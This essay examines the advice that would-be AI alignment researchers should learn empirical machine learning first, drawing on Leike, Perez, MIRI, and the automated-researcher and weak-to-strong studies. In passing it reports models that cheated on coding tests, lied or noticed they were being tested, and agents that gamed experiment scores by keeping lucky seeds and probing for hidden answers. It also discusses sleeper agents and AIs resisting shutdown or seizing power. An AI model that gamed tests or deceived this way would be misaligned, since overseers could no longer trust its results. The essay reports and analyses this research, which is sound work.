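# "Alignment research is ML research": the case for building empirical machine-learning skills first

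## What the advice claims

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. These systems are built with machine learning (ML), which means engineers train them on data or feedback instead of programming their behaviour by hand, and what a system learns may differ from what the engineers wanted. This possibility is more worrying the more capable the system is. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, and then superintelligence, which would do all of that work better than people.

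Some researchers at AI companies, among them Jan Leike and Ethan Perez, recommend becoming competent at ML research and engineering before trying to do original alignment research, and Perez looks for experimental skill in his own collaborators. This skills-first advice has opponents. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that once made up most of the field, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". John Wentworth, an independent researcher, tells newcomers to study broadly and go for the hardest problems.

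### Kinds of alignment research

Empirical alignment research takes its main evidence from experiments on trained models. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes an early example. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but a formula that scores backflips is hard to write. So a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict those choices and turned its predictions into a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot, by trial and error, to raise that score.

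It worked, but the researchers also saw how it could fail. When the human feedback stopped while the robot was still learning, the robot drifted into movements that the reward predictor had not been trained on. The predictor's scores were still confident but now wrong, and the robot learned strange behaviour that scored well.

Conceptual alignment research asks what the problem is and what a solution would have to do, mainly by argument. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), part of a series of such essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, asks how developers could control an AI's motivations well enough to prevent it from going rogue even on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations where going rogue would succeed. Carlsmith's answer has four steps, starting with getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. Developers can't responsibly run the decisive test, because it would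 give the AI a real chance to seize power. They therefore need a justification for inferring how the AI will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones. Experiments can inform that justification, but developing it largely requires argument.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are, which MIRI and others pursue as groundwork for alignment. One of its problems concerns counterfactuals. An agent chooses by comparing what would happen if it took each of its possible actions. If the agent is a computer program whose code already determines which action it will take, then considering any other action means supposing something the code rules out, and it is unclear what should follow from that kind of false supposition. Rob Bensinger of MIRI says its researchers ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals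 almost as soon as they tried to sketch how to align an AGI. He doesn't expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory, but he thinks such basic confusion makes a good design hard to find, just as someone confused about whether chess is computable at all is badly placed to design a good chess program.

Bensinger wrote this in the comments under Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), which classes MIRI's work as conceptual and calls experimental work "applied". Shimi was defending conceptual work, but he thought neither kind could succeed alone. People doing only conceptual research would know what to do but have no way of doing it in time, while those doing only applied research could build and study models without knowing what to be careful of. He meant the distinction to apply to pieces of research, not to people,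 since one person may well do both.

### The claims inside the advice

The skills-first advice usually arrives as a single piece of common sense. It contains at least these claims:

- Alignment problems are ML problems, and researchers should approach them with the same tools.
- Progress on alignment now comes mainly from experiments on models.
- A newcomer should therefore acquire ML skills before attempting original alignment work.

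One can accept some of these claims and reject others, although the "therefore" suggests otherwise. A mathematician who proves theorems about reinforcement learning can regard alignment as an ML problem while doubting that experiments are the way to solve it. Bensinger mentioned lines of research at MIRI, begun in 2017, in which software experiments would test ideas for new foundations of optimization outside the current ML paradigm. Someone who favours that work wants code and experiments but doesn't want today's ML. Bensinger therefore suggested sorting views on two separate scales, one running from whiteboards to code and the other from existing kinds of AI to new ones.

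The career recommendation is also separable from the other claims. Someone might agree that experiments drive progress and still tell a student to start with a small alignment experiment and learn the engineering along the way. They might also tell a trained philosopher to stay in philosophy, arguing that the field has more engineers than people who can say what a model ought to do. Conversely, someone who thinks the central difficulty is conceptual may still recommend an ML degree, because theorists ought to know the systems they theorise about or because the degree leads to a job.

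The claim that experiments drive progress supports the advice to learn ML first only if some further premises hold, and these are more about people than about alignment. One is that the newcomer will run or direct experiments. Another is that conventional ML training teaches this better than working on alignment from the start would. The training also must not take so many years, or narrow the newcomer's view of the problem so much, that the benefit is lost.

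### Leike's 2018 interview

The clearest early statement of the whole view is an interview with Leike that Wiblin and Harris published in March 2018 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Leike was then a research scientist on DeepMind's small technical safety team. He had studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then taken a PhD at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical model of an ideal agent. He then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford because he wanted to continue doing theoretical work. While there, he came to think that empirical research was more valuable for AI safety and that DeepMind was a better place to do it.

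Leike gave two main reasons, which were that empirical work was under-explored and that it was easier to make progress on. Neither implies that theory is mistaken. He said that people should also work on safety using theoretical methods, though this seemed harder to him.

Leike's 2018 point about neglect is also out of date. In 2021 Shimi reported that applied alignment research had "completely dwarfed" conceptual research in researchers, publications and prestige, partly because it draws on skills that universities already teach. If neglect is a reason to choose a kind of research, by then it favored conceptual work over experiments. Only the tractability part of Leike's argument still holds.

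Leike made his remark about AI and AI safety when Wiblin asked how someone already trained in ML could test their fit for the work. He answered that anyone who can do ML research should already have all the skills that safety research needs, and said "these are not like two different things". The problems he had been describing are consistent with this. One was how a system can explore its surroundings without doing anything irreversible. Another was why changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier misread it, and why an attack built against one network also works on others. An ML researcher with no interest in superintelligence could work on either.

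But Leike gave little argument for his claim that these were "really the same problems", and later in the conversation he named an exception. He said the right background for MIRI's programme on highly reliable agent design would probably be a PhD in logic. So his claim applied to the research he was recruiting for, not to everything called AI safety.

Leike warned that he often saw people put too much weight on getting into safety research quickly and too little on building skills. He advised them to switch to safety once they felt confident in their skills, perhaps in the later years of a PhD, and not to worry much in the meantime about working on capabilities, meaning research that makes AI more powerful but not safer. People who tried early on to be independent safety researchers "tend not to be very successful", he said. Leike had seen many applicants, so his observation deserves some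 weight, but he gave no figures. It may also reflect a selection effect, because independent researchers who do well tend to get hired and are then no longer counted as independent.

Leike recommended a PhD in ML as the remedy, for the skills rather than the title. He called it "a package of a number of related skills". The most important was critical judgement, the ability to read a paper and say what is good about it, where it is weak and how to extend it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces candidates and a second learns to tell good from bad. In his view, a researcher first needs to judge ideas well and can then learn to produce them. The other skill was being at ease with questions nobody can answer yet, which an undergraduate degree doesn't select for. He thought online courses and free software could teach the methods but not this ease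 with open questions.

He therefore advised taking the harder courses, publishing a paper before applying, and choosing a supervisor for their availability rather than their fame. He allowed for other routes, such as an industry residency or leaving a doctorate midway for a laboratory, and said research engineers did not strictly need a PhD.

Leike disagreed with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, about how people can tell whether research suits them. As Leike recalled it, Amodei's test was to implement the models from recent papers and see how quickly it went and whether it was fun. Leike would look instead at whether someone keeps thinking about unanswered questions in their spare time and can explain a new idea clearly to someone who doesn't yet understand it. DeepMind had research engineers who were very good at implementation, which freed researchers to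 think about "the more high level and conceptual question". Researchers had to be able to code, but might not do much of it. His version of the advice is therefore less about engineering than it can sound, because he wanted people to learn how to do research first and thought they should learn it in ML.

Leike recommended the ML doctorate partly because DeepMind could not find enough people who had one and also cared about safety. He judged the field's shortage of talent to be much larger than its shortage of money. The labour market of early 2018 explains the urgency of his pitch, but it can't support the same advice in 2026.

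### Where Leike stands in 2026

Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. He still frames alignment as an ML problem, though an unsolved one. His homepage, in a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, defines the "hard problem" as how to train AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that humans find difficult to evaluate.

Leike has become more confident about experiments. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recounts that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning worried him so much in early 2025 that he wrote an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well". Some of the models cheated on coding tests and some lied. His team then measured the problem with automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to lure the model under test into misbehaving, for instance by threatening it with shutdown, and another model judges the transcript. By this measure,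 Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. The fixes were ordinary ML. For one family of failures, the team added some training examples, some reinforcement learning prompts and some data for the reward model, and the failure rate fell to essentially zero.

This is good evidence that experiments can find and remove bad behaviour in current models. But the company is evaluating its own models on its own metric, which Leike calls very imperfect. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, though he estimates that this explains only a minor part of the improvement.

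He acknowledges that present work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, much of the current method will no longer work in the same way, and that problem remains unsolved. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. He plans to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then let it continue the work, instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) contrasts his confidence in step-by-step improvement with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear that there is not enough time.

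People can accept the role of experiments without sharing Leike's optimism. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger agreed in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones. In a September 2026 post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to get one.

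Leike's 2026 posts give no career advice, so readers can only infer whether he would repeat his 2018 advice to newcomers. According to the posts, Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code, whereas people wrote most of it by hand at the start of 2025. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, has so far been harder to automate, though this is less certain than it was. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems cleverer than themselves. The score is how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closes. Two human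 researchers spent seven days on it and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel for five more days, reached 97%. Their best method brought no statistically significant gain on a production model, and some copies tried to game the score. Still, Anthropic suggested that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. Leike (April 2026) was more cautious on X the same day, writing that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that it takes taste to evaluate the results.

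In a later test, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers for reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method from AI agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the proposals addressed, and giving agents a human idea to start from did not help them. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues propose that humans continue to decide what to measure and refine what the agents find. On this evidence, implementing papers quickly is a weaker reason to spend years on ML training than it was when Amodei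 proposed it as a test, but Leike's internal critic, the ability to tell a sound experiment from a flawed one, is harder to do without.

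## Why advocates put experimental skill first

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, says research ideas often fail. In his experience, an experimental project offers many reasonable-sounding ideas, nobody can tell beforehand which will work, and the one that does may be the fifth or the twentieth. If he is right, debating the ideas settles little, and whoever tests them fastest learns the most. Perez also thinks people can learn to work fast, which would make speed a sensible skill for newcomers to practise first.

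Anthropic's experiment with copies of Claude as alignment researchers gives some support to the claim about argument. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions where the team had expected them to fail. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before running experiments. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents that started with a vague direction and formed their ideas as results came in, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Perez would predict this pattern, but the team did not confirm it at full scale, and the result comes from a single problem with a clear score.

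Testing ideas faster shortens the wait for one that works. Suppose the twentieth idea on a list is the first that works. A researcher who tests five ideas a week finds it in 4 weeks, and one who tests a single idea a week needs 20. More generally, if a share *p* of ideas works and a researcher tests *r* of them a week, the average wait is 1/(*p* × *r*) weeks. Doubling the speed halves the wait, but so does doubling *p* by choosing better ideas, and testing faster doesn't help if *p* is zero.

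### How Perez works

In 2024 Perez listed the qualities he looks for in collaborators and gave them rough weights. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, with 45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to make things work at all. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day and high-level choices. Clear communication counts for 5%, and other qualities, such as being a good teammate, make up the last 5%. His ideal collaborator discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next whether it worked.

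Perez tests each idea first with the method that takes the least work. He starts by typing 10 to 100 messages into a chat window, rewriting the prompt as mistakes show up. If that isn't enough, he adds a few worked examples to the prompt. He then tries best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N answers and a second model picks the best. He fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of the behaviour he wants, only after trying these methods. He leaves reinforcement learning until last because it needs more computing time and more complicated code.

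Perez tries to keep each experiment under about 16 hours. A researcher can then start a run in the evening, read the results in the morning and write the next experiment during the day. To keep runs this short, he suggests using a smaller model or a test set of 300 to 1,000 examples. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from April 2024, he treats a month of setup before the first result as a warning sign, though he allows that some ideas are worth it, perhaps including the original work on training language models from human feedback.

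One of Perez's examples is a set of tests for whether models will say that they seek power. Contractors were writing the questions, and each round took about a week. One Friday, Perez told his collaborators that he would have language models write them instead. By the end of the weekend, he had working tests and could produce hundreds. His coding speed helped, and so did his suspicion that the task should be much easier than it was.

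Perez thinks most people can become good or great at this kind of work in 6 to 18 months, mainly through deliberate practice. He says he was still bad at implementation speed about six months into research, and that after five years he had only recently begun to meet some of his own criteria. His estimate is a mentor's judgment, without data on how trainees progressed. It may be optimistic for people in general, because many of his collaborators come through selective fellowships.

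He says his weights apply only to highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. He would tell someone working on attacks against image classifiers to read more of the past research. With junior collaborators, he often chooses the direction himself, so he gives execution more weight. He thinks his bottom-up style probably works less well for a junior researcher who has no mentor.

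Some questions are also not empirical. Before the "sleeper agents" project, which found that safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour from a model, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of failure they should demonstrate. He could not have learned from an experiment which demonstration would be scientifically interesting.

### Ideas or execution

This speed helps only if the list contains an idea that matters. A commenter on the interview described Perez's method as "forward-chain from what seems quick and easy", with some attention to what other people are discussing. The commenter expected this method to produce publications reliably but change almost nothing, because someone else would have done similar work anyway.

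Perez replied that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing research agendas are unpromising or already have enough people. He thinks at least some promising agendas get too little work, and that a fast researcher could double the amount of good work on one of them. He also thinks part of the disagreement is about whether alignment is short of ideas or execution. He added that he sometimes works backwards from a problem too, as he did with sleeper agents.

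The commenter's description also leaves out that Perez often writes a two-page proposal and sends it to people whose judgement he respects. He says the most relevant criticism at that stage is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. This does check a project's importance, but it depends on the judgement of the people around him. A newcomer without such colleagues gets less from it, and colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to question it.

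Perez's case is stronger against the habit he was trying to correct. He had seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, find a persuasive criticism of every direction and lose heart. When a fine-tuning run takes an hour, trying an idea is often quicker than working out whether a criticism of it is sound. But this doesn't show whether the idea would help with much more capable systems, and Perez and his critic still disagree about that as much as before.

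### What alignment teams hire for

The advice once addressed an obvious shortage of engineers, which Andy Jones of Anthropic reported at safety laboratories in 2021. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo told most people entering alignment who weren't already ML researchers to put empirical skills first. He suggested replicating papers and said they could start with first-year university mathematics. He told junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless "until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they would have to do the coding or proving themselves. His main exception was threat modelling, the study of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

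Hiring teams still want these skills, but engineers are no longer the obvious shortage. MATS Research, which runs a mentorship fellowship for newcomers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations strongly preferred what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments on an agenda someone else has set, which is close to Perez's ideal collaborator. But the organisations had many talented junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them, so they tended to hire people who needed little supervision. They trusted a recommendation from a known researcher who had worked with the candidate more than credentials or publications.

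BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports demand for people who can own and lead work independently. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count leaves out the largest AI companies and unadvertised jobs, but it still suggests that technical competence alone is not enough to get a newcomer hired.

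A 2026 notice from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team gives the most detailed account of what one large laboratory wants in researchers. They must be "fairly skilled" engineers, but the team mostly cares how productive they will be with AI coding agents. It allows agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who refuse to use them to fail. It also wants people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence.

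The same team says it tends to base its work on conceptual arguments about future systems, because it expects that much of the research on current models won't carry over to more dangerous ones. So an employer can insist on engineering skill without believing that experiments should set the direction of research.

### Drift and capabilities

People who spend years on ML first may never switch to alignment. Leike, Perez and Ngo give no figures on how many do. The risk depends on which version of the advice someone follows. Perez's trainees practise on alignment projects from the start, so they have little to switch from. Someone doing a five-year doctorate on an unrelated topic has much more time to be drawn elsewhere by interests, friends or salaries.

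Ngo wrote that most of the best research mentors did not yet work on alignment, so a newcomer might have to learn from one who didn't. But doctorates are long and AGI might arrive soon, so as a compromise he advised choosing a supervisor who would be excited to supervise alignment-relevant research.

The other worry is that alignment researchers will speed up AI capabilities even if they never leave the field. Ngo considered this worry for scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems. A model may be better at judging answers than at writing them. Using its judgement to improve its writing makes it more capable, and Ngo thought this could be good or bad. A model may also detect flaws that it doesn't explain. Getting it to explain them correctly, in terms people can follow, helps people supervise it, and Ngo counted that as a gain for alignment.

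In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith takes some comfort from the overlap, arguing that companies have strong economic reasons to solve many of the same problems, since they also need to know when an AI system's work is good. But this also weakens the case for the career advice, because an alignment researcher adds less by working on something that companies would have solved anyway. The worry is therefore a stronger reason to choose projects carefully than to avoid learning ML.

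### When agents run the experiments

Perez gave implementation speed its 45% when people wrote most research code. By June 2026, Claude was generating more than 80% of the new code that Anthropic merged into production, according to Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. These figures measure who writes the code, and deciding what to build is a larger role. For that role, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's much lower figure of 26%.

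Carlsmith gives a reason to expect AI to automate experimental work before conceptual work. If people can tell whether an AI system has done a task well, they can train it on that judgement, or at least keep adjusting it until it improves. Some research has a metric to improve. Most empirical alignment research doesn't, but it resembles ordinary science, where people can check a doubtful interpretation by testing its predictions. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith considers their record at this fairly weak. By this argument, the skills-first advice sends newcomers towards the part of alignment research that AI will most easily take over.

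He isn't certain of the order. Conceptual work needs no slow experiments, and he already finds AI models decent at philosophy. He also expects automated empirical research to help with the rest, for example by testing methods for evaluating arguments that people struggle to judge.

Results from 2026 support his view for problems with a score. In Chen and colleagues' contest between agents and experienced researchers, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues also had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent work on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Agents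 are clearly no longer limited to toy models, although the audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

Fast testing produces false successes as well as real ones. Suppose agents test 400 ideas, of which 20 really work, and the test passes all 20 along with 5% of the others. That gives 20 real successes and 19 false ones, and testing ten times as many ideas leaves the proportion unchanged.

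Agents can also make the test less reliable by cheating. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents kept whichever random seeds happened to score well, and recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of it produced a method they reported. They had kept a separate benchmark hidden from the agents and had other models inspect the code.

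### Taste and practice

Whether all this makes research taste more valuable depends on what the taste is used for. Wen and colleagues suggest that diversity may work as well as taste for choosing methods. When they gave each of nine agents a different vague direction, the group improved faster and achieved a better final result than a group that chose its own directions and converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues, using a newer model, found no benefit even from giving five agents different human ideas. These results give people reason to worry if their main contribution is guessing which training method will raise a fixed score.

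AI agents may still need human help to choose what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta had an agent build sets of test problems (benchmarks) meant to be hard for other AI agents without being broken. Working alone, the agent built a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so it was nearly useless for finding weaknesses. When a person asked in one sentence for a test of whether authors had answered a reviewer's criticism, Claude's score fell to 83. Adding detailed instructions and selected source material lowered it to 66. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the same additions lowered the score only from 91 to 84. The size of the effect is uncertain because each benchmark had only ten tasks, the unaided result came from a single run, and the detailed instructions and sources were added together. Li and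 colleagues also expect the effect to change as models improve.

Someone also has to decide what a good result means. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely run the decisive test on a dangerous system, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these show. Researchers must also judge whether ten encouraging results are independent or share one mistaken assumption. Training agents on human approval makes these judgements harder, because the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. But Bowkis and colleagues also think human judgement is systematically flawed on such questions, so researchers who have acquired taste through experience may still get them wrong.

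Some evidence suggests that experience helps with more ordinary checking. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers get far more out of coding agents than junior ones, because they notice and correct bad designs, while juniors often accept code that someone must later rewrite. The interviewees also expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior people who mainly execute, and more for people with research taste who can direct AI systems. These were impressions from interviews, and AI may take over some of the checking too, as in Meta's experiment, where an AI judge detected that a benchmark had leaked its own answers.

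The senior engineers learned to spot bad code by writing and fixing a lot of it, and juniors who delegate everything to agents will get less of that practice. Nobody yet knows whether supervising agents teaches the same judgement. For now, starting with a small alignment project looks better than a long period of general preparation. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a research lead at the research organisation Timaeus, says people usually overestimate how much they should study first. Starting on an open problem shows them what they need to learn and gives them work to show an employer. Agents can now write most of the code for such a project, but the beginner can still read the raw outputs, guess the result before the run finishes and, if the guess was wrong, find out why.

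## Whether experiments on current models reach the problem

Most sciences correct their mistakes by guessing a result and then checking it. In a 2021 essay, Adam Shimi argued that alignment researchers can rely on this less than other scientists can, because the system they most need to check doesn't exist yet. If he is right, that counts against the skills-first advice's claims that alignment problems are ML problems and that progress now comes mainly from experiments on models.

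Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that has not yet appeared, so nobody can collect data on it or try a drug on a patient. Scientists usually test claims against observations, and engineers build something, see how it fails and try again. Neither can do this directly with human-level AI, because nobody has built it. Once somebody does, it may be so dangerous that there is only one chance to apply a solution. Researchers can experiment on today's models in the meantime, but they also need an argument that their findings will carry over to the later system.

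Shimi still wanted researchers to borrow methods from science and engineering, including experiments, but to apply them with more care than they usually need and to borrow from other fields too. His favourite was theoretical computer science. One of his examples was the argument that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with most goals. Although nobody can survey the goals of future AIs, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified environments, if you take any goal and shuffle which outcomes it rewards, most of the resulting goals make this behaviour optimal. This suggests that an attempt to give an AI a harmless goal could easily fail. The proof doesn't show which goals training produces, and researchers have to look at trained models to find that out.

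### The dispute with MIRI

Later in 2021, Shimi argued with MIRI staff after Eliezer Yudkowsky described most work in the field as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Shimi accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work and said this had put ML researchers off alignment for years. He had also mentored three people who thought they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute, and he had to talk them out of it. So some newcomers were already trying to build skills first, but in mathematics rather than ML.

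Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI had by then spent about four years mainly on experimental work, most of it unpublished. He said Yudkowsky's complaint was that researchers kept applying pressure to a black box from outside instead of opening it. That was why Yudkowsky thought well of Chris Olah, whose interpretability research is about deep learning and has nothing to do with decision theory. Shimi admitted that he had stated his impressions as facts. He had also taken MIRI to mean that other people's work was worthless, when it meant that the work wasn't bringing a solution much closer. Another participant thought his impression was natural, given what MIRI had published.

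Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was about how much anyone can learn from an experiment, and offered to bet that MIRI would find almost any result less informative than the participant did. Bensinger expected the same, because he thought Yudkowsky would already be confident about the results of many of the experiments and would often have reasons to think the other results wouldn't carry over to AGI.

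Someone who holds both views will rarely change their mind because of an experiment, though they may still be right. Yudkowsky could show that he knows the results in advance by writing down his predictions, but nobody can check his reasons for discounting the other results until AGI exists. The participant who had offered the bet also thought insights come much more easily once people can try many things and see what happens, so they expected experiments to improve the theory too.

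### Why MIRI doubts that lessons will carry over

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2018) imagines a world where engineers have learned to build aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but have never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. A character called Beth, who wants to reach the Moon, is working on how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth and keeps returning to where it started. Anyone who can't answer this doesn't understand motion well enough to aim at the Moon, even though the question looks irrelevant to rockets. Conditions high up are also different, so experience with low flights is a poor guide. MIRI's equivalent of the cannonball was the study of "tiling agents", which build successors and need some guarantee of how those successors will behave.

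Some readers objected that Beth could launch rockets and learn from the ones that miss. One pointed out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after a lot of trial and error on easier problems. But the engineers also had laws of motion that hold near both the Earth and the Moon. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which lessons from weak systems will hold for strong ones.

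The analogy does less to explain what exactly goes wrong without the theory. In an earlier essay version, *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, MIRI took up this question using its work on logical uncertainty, or how to reason under uncertainty about mathematical facts. MIRI candidly said that its researchers were not picturing a specific AI system that fails for lack of such a theory, which gives a sceptic little to test.

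MIRI argues against simply launching systems and learning from the results because a failure could kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In a more recent MIRI statement, Bensinger and colleagues add that many of the problems don't naturally appear while systems are too weak to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". They compare testing weak systems to giving someone power in a board game, where the player knows you are watching, to find out whether that person would abuse real power.

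In a 2022 post, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he expected a "sharp left turn", the point when an AI's abilities begin to extend to many new kinds of task but its alignment doesn't. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but humans later gained most of their modern abilities through culture and invented birth control. An AI might likewise gain many of its abilities outside training, where developers can't easily correct it. It might also develop new concepts that developers can't interpret with their tools for reading its thoughts.

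By this standard, Soares thought most newcomers were pursuing research whose goals had little to do with the hard problem. Some had plans that missed it completely, and others studied features of current systems and called that alignment. He made an exception for interpretability, though he thought its researchers were aiming too low. He discussed one experiment with Stuart Armstrong, who was working on how an AI should extend its goals to new situations. Armstrong's team used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures the word always matched the expression, so the labels didn't determine which of the two an image classifier should learn. Given a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, the classifier was meant to detect the ambiguity and ask a person for a label. Armstrong said that philosophy and mathematics had been useful but had, perhaps temporarily, "run their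 course", and that experiments had already improved his theory. Soares agreed that asking for labels was worth implementing, but he didn't see how it would help anyone get a powerful AI to pursue a chosen goal in the first place.

Soares also wrote that he doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn arrives. Good behaviour in current models therefore doesn't count against his view, because he never predicted that they would behave badly. But without such evidence, his view depends heavily on the comparison with evolution. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them care about leaving descendants, whereas AI developers do try to shape what their systems care about and can inspect the results along the way. Soares raises this objection himself and answers that the clever training ideas he has considered all look likely to fail.

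### Weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI researchers, including Jan Leike, tried to study part of this problem experimentally. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed the kind of test that Anthropic later gave its copies of Claude, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. The OpenAI team hoped that the strong model already understood the task from its earlier training, so that a weak supervisor would only have to bring this knowledge out.

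The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do with perfect supervision.

The measure is the share of the gap between the small model and the perfectly supervised large one that the flawed labels recover:

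performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% with perfect supervision. If the large model reaches 75% when it learns from the small one, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. A score of 0 would mean it did no better than its supervisor.

Large models almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. The strongest student recovered only about 25% with the weakest supervisor, but nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Results were worst for predicting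 which ChatGPT answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This task is the closest to how companies train their assistants, and the team concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup is probably too easy. First, future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so a model trained on human labels may simply reproduce human mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small ones. Second, the large models had already been trained on a great deal of human text related to the tasks, whereas no text contains superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. The team made a first check on this second problem with image models pretrained without labels, and these also did better than their weak supervisor.

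The design leaves out the difficulty that worries MIRI most, because nothing in it gives the student a goal of its own or a reason to hide anything from its supervisor. The measure also requires correct answers, which nobody will have for problems that only a superhuman model can solve.

Later work has clarified the method's limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on the strong model's error, which suggest that the weak supervisor must itself be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels makes the strong model copy its mistakes. A nearly perfect score on this measure also doesn't show that a method works outside the test, since the best method from Anthropic's copies of Claude brought no significant gain on a production model.

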